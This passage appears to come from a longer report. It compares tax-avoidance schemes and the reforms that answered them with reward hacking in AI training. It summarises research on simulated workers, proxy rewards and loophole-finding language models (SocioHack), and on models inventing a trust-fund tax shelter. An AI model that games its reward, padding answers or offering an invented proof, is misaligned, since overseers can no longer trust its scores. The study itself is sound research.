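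Patches and broader reforms can be compared on one scale, but their effects are hard to measure. In *Shifting and Other Problems with Taxable Income Elasticity* (2025), Kopczuk writes that research on the taxable income elasticity still doesn't deal adequately with income that moves from one tax to another. If an owner shifts $100 from a personal return taxed at 37 percent to a company taxed at 21 percent, the personal tax loses $37, but the Treasury loses only $16 for now. Counting only the personal tax would make a rule that stopped the shift look more than twice as valuable as it is.

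### Commodity straddles

By 1980, Americans were using pairs of futures contracts, known as straddles, for the year-end rollovers that Stiglitz described. A doctor with a short-term gain of $100,000, for example, could agree to buy silver the following March and sell the same amount that May, then take her loss on one contract in December and her gain on the other in January.

Congress responded to this in two ways in 1981. It removed the mismatch for futures traded on American exchanges by taxing gains and losses every December 31, whether or not the owner had closed the contract, so the doctor's loss and gain now fell in the same year. It patched the rules for other hedged positions by letting an investor deduct only the part of a loss that exceeded her unrealized gain on the other side. If she lost $100,000 and had an unrealized gain of $98,000, she could deduct $2,000.

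The yearly tax on futures was easy to run because the exchanges already settled every contract at a published price each day. Unlike the patch, it didn't require testing whether two positions offset each other. The patch originally left out shares, but Congress extended it to some share hedges in 1984 and to most of the rest in 2004. Hines also lists anti-straddle rules among the provisions Congress used in 1986 to try again to curb avoidance.

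But Congress combined the yearly tax with a new privilege. This was the 60/40 rule described in the section on conversion, which taxes most of the gain on even a brief trade as long-term. At the rates of the time, the blended rate was at most

0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 50 = 32 percent

A speculator who made $100,000 in three weeks paid up to $32,000 in tax, compared with $50,000 under the ordinary rules for short-term gains. Congress had removed a difference in timing but created one between types of income. It then needed special rules for hedges in which only one side qualified for the blended rate. The blended rate gave no advantage from 1988 to 1990, when long-term and short-term rates were equal, but became valuable again when they diverged.

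### Discount bonds

Holders of discount bonds could once wait until maturity to report any income, while the companies that issued the bonds deducted the discount as interest each year. In 1969, Congress began requiring buyers of new corporate bonds to report an equal part of the discount every year.

Spreading a bond's discount equally over its life misstates the interest, because interest compounds and a discount bond earns little at first and much more near the end. The error was small when interest rates were low, but around 1981 they were very high. At 15 percent, a bond that repays $1,000 after thirty years sells for $15.10. The true interest in its first year is $2.27, but an equal yearly share of the discount is $32.83. At the corporate tax rate of 46 percent, deducting that share saved the issuing company $15.10 in tax in one year, as much as it had borrowed. Buyers had to report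 the same $32.83 as income, but a pension fund paid no tax on it.

In 1982, Congress replaced the equal slices with compound interest. The company could then deduct $2.27 in the first year, and the holder had to report the same amount. This ended the exaggerated deductions on new bonds, whatever the interest rate, and officials no longer had to judge whether a bond's buyer or seller was trying to avoid tax. The reform dealt only with timing, so an untaxed lender can still receive interest that a taxed borrower deducts.

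Two gaps remained in the rule. One concerns bonds that fall in price after a company issues them, because interest rates rise. Someone who buys such a bond for $90 and receives $100 at maturity earns $10 in much the same way as the buyer of a new discount bond. Since 1984, the law has generally treated that $10 as ordinary income, but the buyer can usually wait to report it until she sells the bond or it matures.

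The other, wider gap is that the rule covers debt, so it doesn't automatically reach a box spread, which uses options to make the same payment. Congress's 1993 patch against such trades didn't stop BOXX, a box-spread fund, from growing to billions of dollars.

### Hedged sales of shares

The 1997 rule on hedged shares covers more than the short sales described earlier. It treats an investor as having sold her shares if a contract passes on "substantially all" of her risk of loss and opportunity for gain. Gentry and Schizer (2003), in *Frictions and Tax-Motivated Hedging*, explain that investors therefore keep a little of both. For example, the owner of a $100 share might buy the right to sell it at $95 and sell someone else the right to buy it at $115. She then bears only the first $5 of any loss and keeps only the first $15 of any gain. Tax lawyers call this a collar and generally believe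 that it doesn't count as a sale. In 2003, the government indicated that a band of 25 percent of the share's value was wide enough.

A collar with a band from $95 to $115 leaves an owner with nearly all her risk if the share rarely moves by more than 10 percent in a year, because the price will probably stay within the band. If the share often halves or doubles, the same collar leaves her with almost none. According to a Jotwell review of a paper by Thomas Brennan, the official guidance does not account for this difference. Brennan wanted officials to use delta, the measure he and Schizer later criticised because people can manipulate it.

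Companies can also hedge by selling a security to the public. In an example from Gentry and Schizer, a company owns shares of another firm that cost it $20 each and are now worth $100 each. For $100, it sells investors a five-year security that pays 6 percent a year. When the security matures, investors receive the value of one share if it is worth $100 or less, $100 if it is worth between $100 and $120, and $100 plus 83 percent of any excess above $120. The company has its cash, bears no risk of loss, and keeps just enough of the possible gain to avoid the rule.

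If it sold the shares, it would owe 35 percent of $80, or $28 a share. Waiting five years at an interest rate of 5 percent reduces the present value of that tax to about $22, a saving of about $6. A version that runs for thirty years would save more than $21.

Gentry and Schizer found 61 such deals between 1993 and 2001, worth $24 billion. In the two days before a company issued the securities, the shares it was hedging fell by an average of 3.3 percent relative to their expected price. On a $100 share, that drop uses up more than half of the $6, and the company also pays its bankers. The issuers' own shares generally rose when they announced a deal, which suggests that investors thought the tax savings and other benefits exceeded these costs.

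Most hedging probably takes place in private contracts with securities dealers, which don't have to be announced in advance and which a dealer can carry out in stages. Liberty Media disclosed in 2002 that it had hedged $3.2 billion of shares with public securities and $9.2 billion privately, but it is only one company, and few others report so much detail. Because the sample starts four years before the rule and leaves out private contracts, it doesn't show how much hedging the rule prevented or how much it merely changed.

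Schizer's *Frictions as a constraint on tax planning* (2001) explains why investors rarely sidestepped the 1999 rule on contracts linked to hedge funds, described in the section on conversion, although they commonly sidestepped the nearly identical 1997 rule. The 1999 rule has the same "substantially all" test, so a contract that passed on a little less of the fund's return should have escaped it, just as similar contracts escaped the 1997 rule. But dealers couldn't supply the contract. A dealer who sells a collar on a listed share protects itself by buying and selling the share as its price moves. It can't do the same with stakes in a hedge fund, because they don't trade every day.

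Schizer concludes that a narrow rule can work if some cost or obstacle outside the tax law blocks the nearest substitutes. Lawmakers can look for such an obstacle before they write the rule, but they can't rely on it to last because dealers find new ways to hedge. According to Brennan and Schizer, a multibillion-dollar case about the 1999 rule was before the courts by 2024.

Weisbach thought the 1997 rule had only moved the line between selling and holding and made the law more complicated for no obvious gain. On his approach, the answer depends on what hedgers would otherwise have done. Owners who would have sold their shares now pay the tax they were avoiding, while those who would have kept them pay nothing either way but must keep bearing a risk they would rather pass to someone else. The Treasury could have narrowed the band of risk that owners must keep. Both laws called for regulations,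 and *When the IRS Prefers Not to*, an article in a Harvard law journal, blames the lack of them for confusion and abuse.

### Owners' pay in Norway

From 1992, Norway had a dual income tax, which taxed capital income at 28 percent and wages at a top rate that had reached about 55 percent by 2000. Slemrod had pointed out in 1989 that different rates on capital and wage income are hard to maintain when an unincorporated business earns both. Norway split the profit of these businesses by formula. The tax office multiplied the capital in the business by an assumed rate of return, taxed that amount as capital income, and taxed the rest like wages, whether or not the owner took it out of the business.

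Suppose a company has 1 million kroner of capital, the assumed return is 10 percent, and it makes a profit of 1 million before paying its only owner. Under the split, she pays 28 percent on 100,000 and, at the top rate, 55 percent on 900,000, for a total of 523,000. If the split doesn't apply, she pays 280,000.

The split applied to a company only if people who worked in it held at least two thirds of the shares. Two owners of identical companies could in principle have swapped 34 percent stakes. Each would have kept the same income and paid 243,000 kroner less tax, provided that the authorities accepted the other owner as a genuine outsider. The share of companies that fell under the split dropped from more than half in 1992 to about a third in 2000. Some owners surely had other reasons to bring in partners, and estimates of how much pay owners relabelled as capital income are indirect,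 because nobody observes what their work was worth. Companies could also deduct part of their employees' wages before the formula assigned any pay to the owner, which left many owners with little or no income taxed as wages.

In 2006, Norway abolished the split for companies, so the two-thirds threshold no longer applied to them. It adopted the allowance for a normal return described in the previous section. On profit above the allowance, the company paid 28 percent and the owner paid 28 percent of the remainder, a combined 48.2 percent. The government had cut the top rate on wages to 47.8 percent, so an owner in the top bracket no longer gained by calling her pay profit.

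Owners could still respond. Because the government announced the tax well in advance, companies paid exceptionally large dividends in 2005 and very small ones in 2006, and many owners put part of the money straight back as new share capital. This is the rush before a deadline that Hines describes, and it makes simply comparing dividends before and after the reform nearly useless.

After 2006, an owner could also borrow from her own company and spend the money without declaring a dividend, until Norway started taxing most such loans as dividends in 2015. If she moved abroad and waited five years before selling her shares, she could escape the tax on her earlier gains, until Norway closed that route in 2022. Both changes patched gaps that arise because the second tax falls due only when money passes from the company to an owner living in Norway.

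### Comparing the reforms

| Reform | Mismatch | What changed | The original scheme | What opened up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US straddles, 1981 | Gains taxed only at sale | Yearly tax on futures, delayed losses on other hedges | Ended for futures | Lower blended rate on futures |
| US discount bonds, 1969 and 1982 | Interest taxed late, then deducted too fast | Compound interest counted every year | Ended for new bonds | Options that pay like bonds |
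| US hedged shares, 1997 | Gains taxed only at sale | Nearly perfect hedges count as sales | Ended for short sales of the same share | Collars and exchangeable securities |
| Norwegian split, 1992 | Wages taxed more than profits | Formula divides the profit | Continued outside the two-thirds line | Outside shareholders |
| Norwegian shareholder tax, 2006 | Wages taxed more than profits | Similar total tax on both | Little left to gain at the top rate | Early dividends, company loans, emigration |

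Reforms that removed a mismatch within a class of contracts or companies worked better against the original scheme than reforms that tried to recognise it. Nobody has revived the silver straddle for futures taxed every December, and the rule taxing compound interest on new bonds has not needed repeated changes as interest rates moved. If a rule depends on recognising a scheme, people have a reason to change the feature that triggers it, such as the last few percent of a share's risk or a third of a company's ownership.

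This evidence is weaker than it appears. Congress removed the mismatch where this was easy, for futures with a published daily price and bonds with payments fixed by contract. Private companies have no such price on which to base a yearly tax. Listed shares do, but Congress still chose a patch for them in 1997, so ease of valuation doesn't explain everything. All of these reforms also came with other tax changes. The 1981 act cut tax rates and changed depreciation, and Norway changed its taxes on wages and profits together. None of the reforms has a comparison group of similar taxpayers who kept the old rules for long, and the avoidance that matters most, such as Liberty Media's private hedges, usually leaves no public record.

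Every reform in the table also left an opening for avoidance where its coverage ended or another mismatch began. Weisbach traces the wash-sale rule, the limit on capital losses, the straddle rules and the discount-bond rules to the realization requirement, and calls these a tiny fragment of the rules that depend on it. Ending the requirement for futures made a few of these rules unnecessary for futures but changed nothing for shares. Even large reforms tax some similar activities differently. Under one well-known flat-tax proposal, he notes, an independent contractor could deduct her business costs, but an employee doing the same work could not.

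A partial reform can even make avoidance easier. In *Corporate tax reform in the wake of the 2025 tax law*, Gale, Looney and Patel (2026) argue that Congress has moved the US corporate tax partway from a tax on income to a tax on cash flow, and that the hybrid treats different kinds of investment and financing differently. A full cash-flow tax would not distort the choice of investment or financing. One result of the hybrid is the negative tax on debt-financed equipment discussed in the section on deferral. Gale and colleagues recommend completing the move to cash flow. Going back to slower deductions could also remove the negative tax, so consistency alone is not a reason to prefer a cash-flow tax.

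The 1950 tax on the business income of American nonprofit organizations is a rare example of a reform that removed one difference between taxpayers and left others in place. Before the tax, New York University owned the C.F. Mueller Company, a pasta maker that an alumnus had given it, and Mueller's profits were exempt from the federal corporate tax. Hines suggests that the university was in no hurry to sell, since a taxable buyer would have paid less for the company. Rather than write a rule about gifts of companies to universities, Congress taxed nonprofits on income from any business unrelated to their purpose, however they had acquired it. Their interest income stayed largely exempt, so charities could still lend to taxpayers who deduct the interest.

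### Why legislatures prefer patches

Unlike a patch, removing a mismatch also affects people who never used the scheme. Taxing gains on all listed shares every year would have ended the use of short sales against appreciated shares, collars and exchangeable securities to defer tax. It would also have taxed founders who simply kept their shares and, unless the law exempted them, a far larger number of ordinary shareholders. Those people would object, whereas few voters would defend collars, and a patch still lets lawmakers say that they have acted.

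Brennan and Schizer call the usual result a "Band-Aid" and find that such rules are often ineffective or even counterproductive. They expect Congress to keep writing them, so they propose a procedure for writing them better. Lawmakers would first ask whether a new type of planning does enough harm to need a response, and whether a rule could reach it without burdening ordinary transactions. They would then use a simple filter to exempt everything that clearly poses no problem, and apply an expensive, exact test only to the rest. For the hedged shares, a filter might exempt anyone who keeps a large part of the risk in both directions, so officials would have to value only the tighter collars.

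Hines also wants governments to ask the opening question, but his approach and Brennan and Schizer's can give different answers. A scheme that any firm can copy may greatly reduce tax revenue and still cost society less than the search for its replacement. Brennan and Schizer's test would probably lead Congress to act against such a scheme. Hines would leave it alone, or even publicize it, if the mismatch behind it had to stay and he expected the industry to find a new scheme within a year.

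## Does reward hacking in AI have comparable structural causes?

Researchers who train AI systems face a problem that looks like tax avoidance. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its behaviour to earn more of it. Reward hacking occurs when the program earns a high reward without achieving what the reward was meant to measure. Taxpayers and programs both respond to a rule that measures something slightly different from what its author cared about.

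### Simulated workers who avoided tax

Tax avoidance and reward hacking occurred together in a simulated economy. Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2020), in *The AI Economist*, trained four simulated workers to gather wood and stone, trade them and build houses. A planner program set income tax rates at the start of each of ten tax periods and learned to raise a score that multiplied equality by total output. The workers' reward rose with their after-tax income and fell with their effort. Without being told to look for tax savings, they learned to alternate between high and low incomes, so they paid less tax than if they had earned the average in every period.

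This worked because the tax rate fell as income rose over part of the range. Suppose a tax takes 40 percent of the first $50 a worker earns in a year and 20 percent of anything above that. The table compares this tax with one whose rates rise with income and with a flat tax.

| Income in two years | 40 percent, then 20 percent | 20 percent, then 40 percent | 30 percent throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
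| $50 and $50 | $40 | $20 | $30 |
| $100 and $0 | $30 | $30 | $30 |

A worker who bunches her income saves $10 if tax rates fall as income rises, because half of her income reaches the lower-rate bracket, but loses $10 if rates rise with income. A later version, *The AI Economist* (2021), accordingly found no bunching under the US federal schedule, whose rates rise with income. The planner's schedule in that version charged its highest rates on incomes between 39 and 160 coins and its lowest on the ranges just below and just above. A skilled worker could therefore gain by earning enough in one period to reach the lower-rate range above 160 coins.

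In Stiglitz's terms, the workers exploited the difference between their own tax rates at different times. Real taxpayers face rates that rise with income, so they would shift income the other way. Vickrey's averaging method would have stopped the workers because it taxes the running total of income.

In the 2020 version, the planner's schedule still scored 16 percent higher than the next best one, so a designer with several goals may be right to tolerate some avoidance. That result comes from a toy economy in which workers could freely choose when to work, which most employees can't do.

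The workers did what their reward encouraged, so they were not hacking it. The gap was between the planner's goal and the tax rates it used to pursue that goal. Zheng and colleagues describe optimal taxation as a form of reward shaping, which means adding extra rewards to steer a learner.

### Rewards for going in circles

Extra rewards can backfire. In an experiment from the late 1990s, a program learning to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal earned a bonus for getting closer and lost nothing for moving away, so it learned to ride in circles. In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell worked out which extra rewards are safe.

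Suppose a robot stands two steps from a charger and earns 3 points for reaching it. Points lose a tenth of their value with each step of delay, so the 3 points are worth 2.70 to a robot that walks straight there. The table shows the present value of two ways of behaving under three different rewards.

| Reward | Walks to the charger | Steps forward and back forever |
|---|---|---|
| 3 points for reaching the charger | 2.70 | 0 |
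| The same, plus 1 point for every step closer | 4.60 | 5.26 |
| The same 3 points, plus a Ng, Harada and Russell bonus | 4.70 | 2.00 |

In the second row, the robot does best by never charging. The bonus in the third row has the form

F = γ × Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s is the robot's position before a step, s′ is its position afterwards, and γ is the discount factor, 0.9 in this case. The potential Φ is a number that the designer assigns to each position. If Φ is minus the distance to the charger, moving from two steps away to one step away earns 0.9 × (−1) − (−2) = 1.1 points, and moving back loses 0.8. In the present value of these bonuses, each later position's Φ appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so everything cancels except the starting position's Φ. A robot that starts two steps away therefore collects 2 extra points whatever it does.

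Ng, Harada and Russell proved that a bonus of this form never changes which policy, or rule for choosing actions, is best. They also proved that a bonus of any other form makes the wrong policy best in at least one environment.

A hedge can earn a profit much as the robot's loop earns reward. In Stiglitz's examples, the hedge leaves an investor's wealth before tax unchanged, but she profits because her short-term loss saves more tax than she owes on the matching long-term gain. If the law taxed every change in wealth at one rate as it happened, the tax saved and the tax owed would cancel. Her wealth would then correspond to Φ, because a round trip that left it unchanged would also leave her tax unchanged. Like interest in Vickrey's method, the factor γ makes the total the same in present value whatever the order of events.

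Ng, Harada and Russell wrote about training machines, so the comparison with hedges is only an analogy. Their bonus is meant to leave behaviour unchanged, whereas governments tax people to raise money and often to change their behaviour.

### How accurate a substitute has to be

The theorem on bonuses assumes that the designer starts with the right reward, but often she has only a substitute, called a proxy. In 2022, Joar Skalse and colleagues asked when a proxy is safe. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), a paper from researchers at Edinburgh and Stanford, restates their definition, under which two rewards are hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders.

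Suppose a designer values a dusted room at 2 points and a swept room at 1, but the proxy gives a cleaning robot 1 point for either. If the robot switches from dusting two rooms to sweeping three, its score rises from 2 to 3 while the true value of its work falls from 4 to 3, so the two rewards are hackable. A proxy that gave 4 points for dusting and 2 for sweeping would be safe because it would always rank the robot's options as the designer does. A proxy that gave the same score whatever the robot did would also never reverse a ranking, but the robot could learn nothing from it. Such a reward is called trivial in the theory.

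Skalse and colleagues proved that if the robot can vary its behaviour freely, a proxy that is neither trivial nor hackable must rank all the available policies exactly as the true reward does. Varying freely means that the available policies include every small adjustment around some starting point, such as dusting slightly more often and sweeping slightly less. The result holds because a policy's expected reward is a weighted sum of how often the robot does each thing in each situation. If the proxy and the true reward rank policies differently, some small adjustment raises the proxy reward and lowers the true one.

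A designer can avoid this result if the robot has only a few policies to choose from. Suppose it has three programs, worth 1, 2 and 3 points to the designer. A proxy that scores them 1, 2 and 2 never reverses a ranking, though it can't separate the best two. Skalse and colleagues claimed that a useful proxy of this kind exists for any finite set of policies. The 2026 paper found that the claim needs one more condition. If the three programs dust all the time, half the time and never, and sweep otherwise, their behaviour lies on a single line. Any reward must then rise steadily, fall steadily or stay flat from the first program to the last, so it can't score them 1, 2 and 2. The correction doesn't affect the impossibility result for freely varying behaviour, which the 2026 paper derives again from a more general theory.

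The definitions apply to taxes if we treat after-tax return as a proxy for the return before tax. Under Samuelson's conditions, a tax takes the same share of every true return, so the ranking of investments doesn't change. But if an investor pays 37 percent on interest of 5 percent and 20 percent on a gain of 4.5 percent, she keeps 3.15 percent of the interest and 3.6 percent of the gain, and the ranking reverses.

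Stiglitz's perfect capital market resembles the robot that can vary its behaviour freely, since investors can build whatever position they like. Frictions limit their options. Neither Skalse and colleagues nor Stiglitz drew this parallel, and their theorems differ greatly in strength. Stiglitz showed which trades would bring an investor's tax to zero. The theorem on proxies shows only that there are two policies that the proxy and the true objective rank in opposite order. It doesn't show that a program will find them, or that much harm will follow if it does.

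### Three kinds of faulty reward

A theory of where reward hacking comes from needs a list of the ways a reward can go wrong, like the one Stiglitz had for taxes. In 2022, Alexander Pan, Kush Bhatia and Jacob Steinhardt proposed a list of three types of error. The table pairs each type with the income tax feature it most resembles. Neither Pan and colleagues nor Stiglitz proposed this analogy.

| Error | What goes wrong | Nearest tax feature |
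|---|---|---|
| Misweighting | The reward counts the right things with the wrong relative weights | Interest taxed at 37 percent and long-term gains at 20 |
| Scope | The reward measures the right thing over too little time or space | Gains that count only when the owner sells |
| Ontological | The reward measures a different thing that is meant to stand for the right one | Basis, when it differs from what the owner has really paid or lost |

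In one simulation, a program controlled some of the cars on a highway with an entry ramp. The designers wanted short journeys but rewarded average speed. If ten cars drive at 60 miles an hour while two wait on the ramp, the average speed is 50. If all twelve share the road at 45, the average is only 45, although every car arrives. The more capable version of the program learned to keep cars waiting on the ramp.

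The first two pairings are close. A wrong weight encourages conversion, and a measure that ignores part of the calendar encourages deferral. Stiglitz's other source, differences between taxpayers, has no obvious counterpart. Measuring each person's income correctly would not remove it, since a mother could still give a bond to her lower-taxed daughter. It therefore fits poorly as an error of scope, though it could be called one because the tax office assesses the borrower and the lender separately and overlooks what they save together. The ontological error matches artificial losses, which are not on Stiglitz's list.

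Pan and colleagues also found that more capable programs often earned a higher proxy reward but a lower true reward than weaker ones, sometimes after a sudden change in behaviour. The closest tax parallel is the spread of cheap short selling, which brought wealthy investors closer to the behaviour that is optimal in Stiglitz's model, though the records show no similar sudden change.

### Patching simulated rules

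Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) argue in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* that rewards and regulations have the same structure, because both define measurable outcomes, thresholds and exceptions while stating their purpose only in part. They built SocioHack, a set of 72 simulated rule systems. Of these, 32 reconstruct real regulations as they stood before anyone closed a known loophole, 20 contain planted loopholes, and 20 move the rules with planted loopholes into invented worlds such as a magical academy.

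The researchers trained a language model, Qwen3-30B, on these systems. Qwen read the rules and the scoring scheme and wrote plans to score highly. A second model, Gemini 3 Flash, worked out which actions each plan involved and how many points they would earn. A plan that broke a rule earned nothing. After each successful exploit, Gemini wrote a new rule against it, which Qwen had to follow in the next round. Each system had ten rounds of six plans.

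On the 32 historical systems, the plans covered an average of 61.25 percent of the changes that real institutions later made. In the airline system, for example, a traveller earns a point for every dollar saved on a ticket. If a direct flight to Denver costs $300 and a flight to Salt Lake City with a change in Denver costs $200, a traveller going to Denver can buy the cheaper ticket and leave at the stop. This works because the airline charges different prices for the same seat, much as the law taxes the same return at different rates. The model's plan combined this trick with carrying only hand luggage, since checked bags would go on to the final city. A single plan matched nine of the ten real amendments.

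The model was not prompted to look for loopholes, but training pushed it to search for new methods. It got a higher reward for beating the best score so far, and each patch blocked the methods that had worked before.

Training also accounts for less of the headline figure than it seems to. The untrained model covered 53.75 percent of the historical changes when it wrote all 60 plans at once. These loopholes are public, so its pretraining data may have included them. In the invented worlds, where memory helps less, the untrained model covered more than the trained one, 60.6 percent against 52.1 percent.

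Liu and colleagues continued the cycle of exploits and patches for 100 rounds in five of the historical systems.

| Rule system | Loopholes found | Patches at the end | Real amendments matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| US government procurement | 46 | 42 | 80% |
| Airline tickets | 65 | 54 | 70% |
| Basketball salary cap | 12 | 12 | 30% |
| Drug patents | 64 | 58 | 70% |
| Credit cards | 32 | 32 | 80% |

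The patches had some effect. Scores mostly peaked early, and in four of the five systems, none of the six plans in the last round obeyed all the rules. But the model continued to find loopholes until late in the run, and later plans often kept the old method but reworded it to fit the new rule. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the kind of patch used. Many patches restricted the visible way of scoring points but left the mechanism alone. American investors similarly replaced short sales with collars after 1997.

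Harsher penalties didn't help much either. When the researchers multiplied the penalties in the scoring scheme by up to 20, the model took longer to find its first loophole but eventually found about as many.

The cycle differs from the one in Hines's model, where a quick ban encourages invention because the inventor may keep using her scheme. In SocioHack the inventor loses the scheme too, and the search continues because there is always another round to win. The experiment also has no equivalent of the 1982 reform of discount bonds, because Liu and colleagues didn't rewrite any system to remove the flaw behind its loopholes. It therefore doesn't show whether that would have worked better than patching.

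In one of the historical systems, which concerns multinational companies that shift profits to low-tax countries, the trained model matched 80 percent of the real amendments. The researchers also tried four ways of restraining the model during training on this system and two others. The most effective one made the model's plans less varied, which reduced the average share of amendments matched from 70 to 57 percent.

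These results depend on language models judging one another. Gemini scored the plans and decided whether each one matched a real amendment. People who checked 100 of those matching decisions agreed with 93, although two human annotators agreed with each other on only 83. People also accepted about 90 percent of the actions that Gemini identified in the plans. Liu and colleagues present the results as evidence that the mechanism exists and don't claim to measure economic damage. A plan that scores well in the simulation could fail in practice because of a cost or court ruling that the simulation omits.

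### Repairing the reward

In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey from Fudan University, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue against fixing hacks one at a time. They trace reward hacking to three causes: designers compress a complicated goal into a simple score, training searches hard for whatever raises that score, and the program and its evaluator adapt to each other until they share blind spots. If these causes remain, removing one hack leaves room for the next. They add that a fixed test made of known hacks would lead developers to block old exploits and miss new ones.

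Their remedies correspond to the three forces. The first is to compress less, for example by scoring truthfulness and clarity separately or by grading each step of a proof as well as the answer. The second is to limit the search by keeping the program close to an earlier version that people trust, or by stopping training before the score and the real quality diverge. The third is to update the evaluator as the program changes.

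Tax economists would call only the first of these structural, because it resembles measuring income more accurately. Limiting the search works like a friction, such as the $3,000 cap on capital losses, which makes a mismatch less profitable without removing it. Wang and colleagues accept that weaker optimisation doesn't repair an unreliable reward. Updating the evaluator in response to new behaviour is roughly what Congress does when it patches the tax code again. Wang and colleagues warn that updating the evaluator can also fail, because an evaluator and a program that learn only from each other may settle on the same shortcut. They want fresh human judgements, or an evaluator trained to look for the program's exploits, to prevent this.

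The survey reports one finding that favours patches. Evaluators often prefer long answers, so programs learn to pad theirs. According to Wang and colleagues, measuring this bias and subtracting it often works better than general methods for making the evaluator more robust. They base their overall argument on many separate studies and do not test one kind of remedy against another.

Their account of compression also shows a difference from tax. Suppose a checker gives 1 point for a correct final answer. A valid proof and an invented argument that ends with the same number both earn the point. Because the reward doesn't distinguish between them, the program chooses the easier one. Stiglitz's shelters depend on the opposite flaw, since the law taxes equivalent things differently and the investor chooses the one with the lower tax.

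The artificial losses are closer to the invented proof. When an American deducts a foreigner's $80 loss, the law treats someone who has only the paperwork of a loss the same as someone who has lost $80. On this reading, reward hacking in language models is more like the schemes that Blair-Stanek and colleagues classed as legal cleverness than like deferral or arbitrage.

### Language models as tax planners

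SocioHack examines what a model does when a reward favours loopholes. Researchers have also asked models directly to find them. Van Durme, Holzenberger and Blair-Stanek (2022), in *Shelter Check*, proposed using AI to search the tax law for avoidance strategies so that Congress or the Treasury could close them first. They used a later dataset of the same name, containing 36 strategies, to test how well models could now do this.

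The models were weak at checking strategies. The researchers replaced one step in each strategy so that it was certain to fail, then asked three models from 2025 whether the result was at least arguable under the law. OpenAI's o3 wrongly accepted 12 of the 36 strategies, Google's Gemini 2.5 accepted 14 and Anthropic's Claude 4 accepted 20, often by assuming convenient facts that nobody had stated. When asked whether the strategies were legally correct, all three models rejected every one. But the experts had rewritten the faulty steps until that happened, so this second result is weak evidence of the models' ability.

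The same three models also had to fill in one missing step in an otherwise complete strategy. Gemini did best after seeing one worked example, getting the step fully correct slightly more than half the time.

Inventing whole strategies was harder. Two models from 2024, OpenAI's o1-preview and Claude 3.5, each wrote 36 strategies after receiving the relevant passages of law, the background facts and the goal. A tax expert judged that 11 of o1-preview's strategies and 7 of Claude 3.5's worked. One of o1-preview's strategies seemed to be new to tax lawyers.

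It uses a common trust fund, in which a bank pools money from several trusts to invest. Suppose a taxpayer and two charities own equal shares of such a fund. The fund takes two offsetting positions, and one gains $300,000 while the other loses $300,000. The fund closes the losing position first and passes a third of the loss, $100,000, to the taxpayer. She then leaves the fund. In a later accounting period of the same year, the fund closes the winning position, and the whole gain goes to the charities, which owe no tax on it. If the taxpayer can set her loss against short-term gains taxed at 37 percent, she saves $37,000.

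The 1981 rule that delays losses on hedged positions doesn't stop this strategy, because both positions close within a year. The rule addressed the timing of gains and losses, whereas the strategy saves tax through differences between taxpayers, another of Stiglitz's sources. Blair-Stanek and colleagues note that o1-preview's training data might have included an unpublished version of the strategy, but they think this unlikely because advisers guard such plans closely. They gave the strategy to researchers at the IRS. In the abstract of the peer-reviewed version of their paper, published in March 2026, they describe the strategy as "apparently novel".

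TaxProf Blog's *ChatGPT Generates a Novel Tax Strategy* (2026) quotes the same researchers recalling their prediction that AI would generate strategies from the text of the law alone. The experiment comes close to that, but experts had selected the relevant parts of the provisions behind a known strategy for each prompt, so the AI did not have to search hundreds of thousands of pages for provisions to combine.

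Models also judged strategies poorly. When they graded complete strategies with the same instructions as the tax expert, their grades correlated with the expert's at only 0.30 to 0.48, where 1 would mean that both ranked the strategies identically. This is a reason for caution about SocioHack, although it is easier to decide whether a plan matches a known amendment than whether it would survive in court.

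The scores probably understate what current models can do, since developers have replaced all five models tested. Blair-Stanek and colleagues have promised to rerun their tests on new models. SocioHack's result on profit shifting is more recent, but it measures agreement with past reforms, not whether a plan is legally sound.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Many tax savings require a second party. The gold trade needs a lightly taxed lender, and the new trust-fund strategy needs charities to absorb the gain. A program can pad its answers without a second party. The simulated workers could trade with one another, but each could also lower its tax alone by bunching its own income. Stiglitz's methods for a single investor, such as holding an appreciated share until death, are therefore better models for reward hacking than his trades between people in high and low tax brackets.

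Prices also limit tax avoidance in a way that has no counterpart in training. Investors can bid up the price of tax-exempt bonds until the exemption is worth nothing to the people who hold them. If a thousand copies of a program learn that long answers score higher, the thousandth gains as much as the first. Nobody pays for access to the flaw, so it keeps its full value until the developer changes the reward.

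Frictions also work differently. A larger hedge ties up more of an investor's money with her broker, while a program needs only more attempts, and SocioHack allowed 60 for each system. But a developer controls how hard the program searches and can stop the training or discard the result, whereas a government can't decide how many hours tax lawyers spend looking for schemes. Retroactive rules also have fewer drawbacks for developers, who don't have to worry, as Hines did, that people will stop making ordinary investments.

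Tax avoidance and reward hacking differ most in how well the target can be defined. Economic income is often hard to measure, but Haig and Simons's one-line definition lets economists say exactly what an income tax without mismatches would measure. Wang and colleagues treat a language model's true objective as something nobody observes directly, with qualities such as truthfulness and safety that are hard to define simply. A developer who wants to remove the gap between reward and purpose therefore often has no formula to compare the reward with. She does have a formula when a robot has to reach a charger, and she can then use Ng, Harada and Russell's condition to work out which bonuses she can add without changing the optimal behavior.
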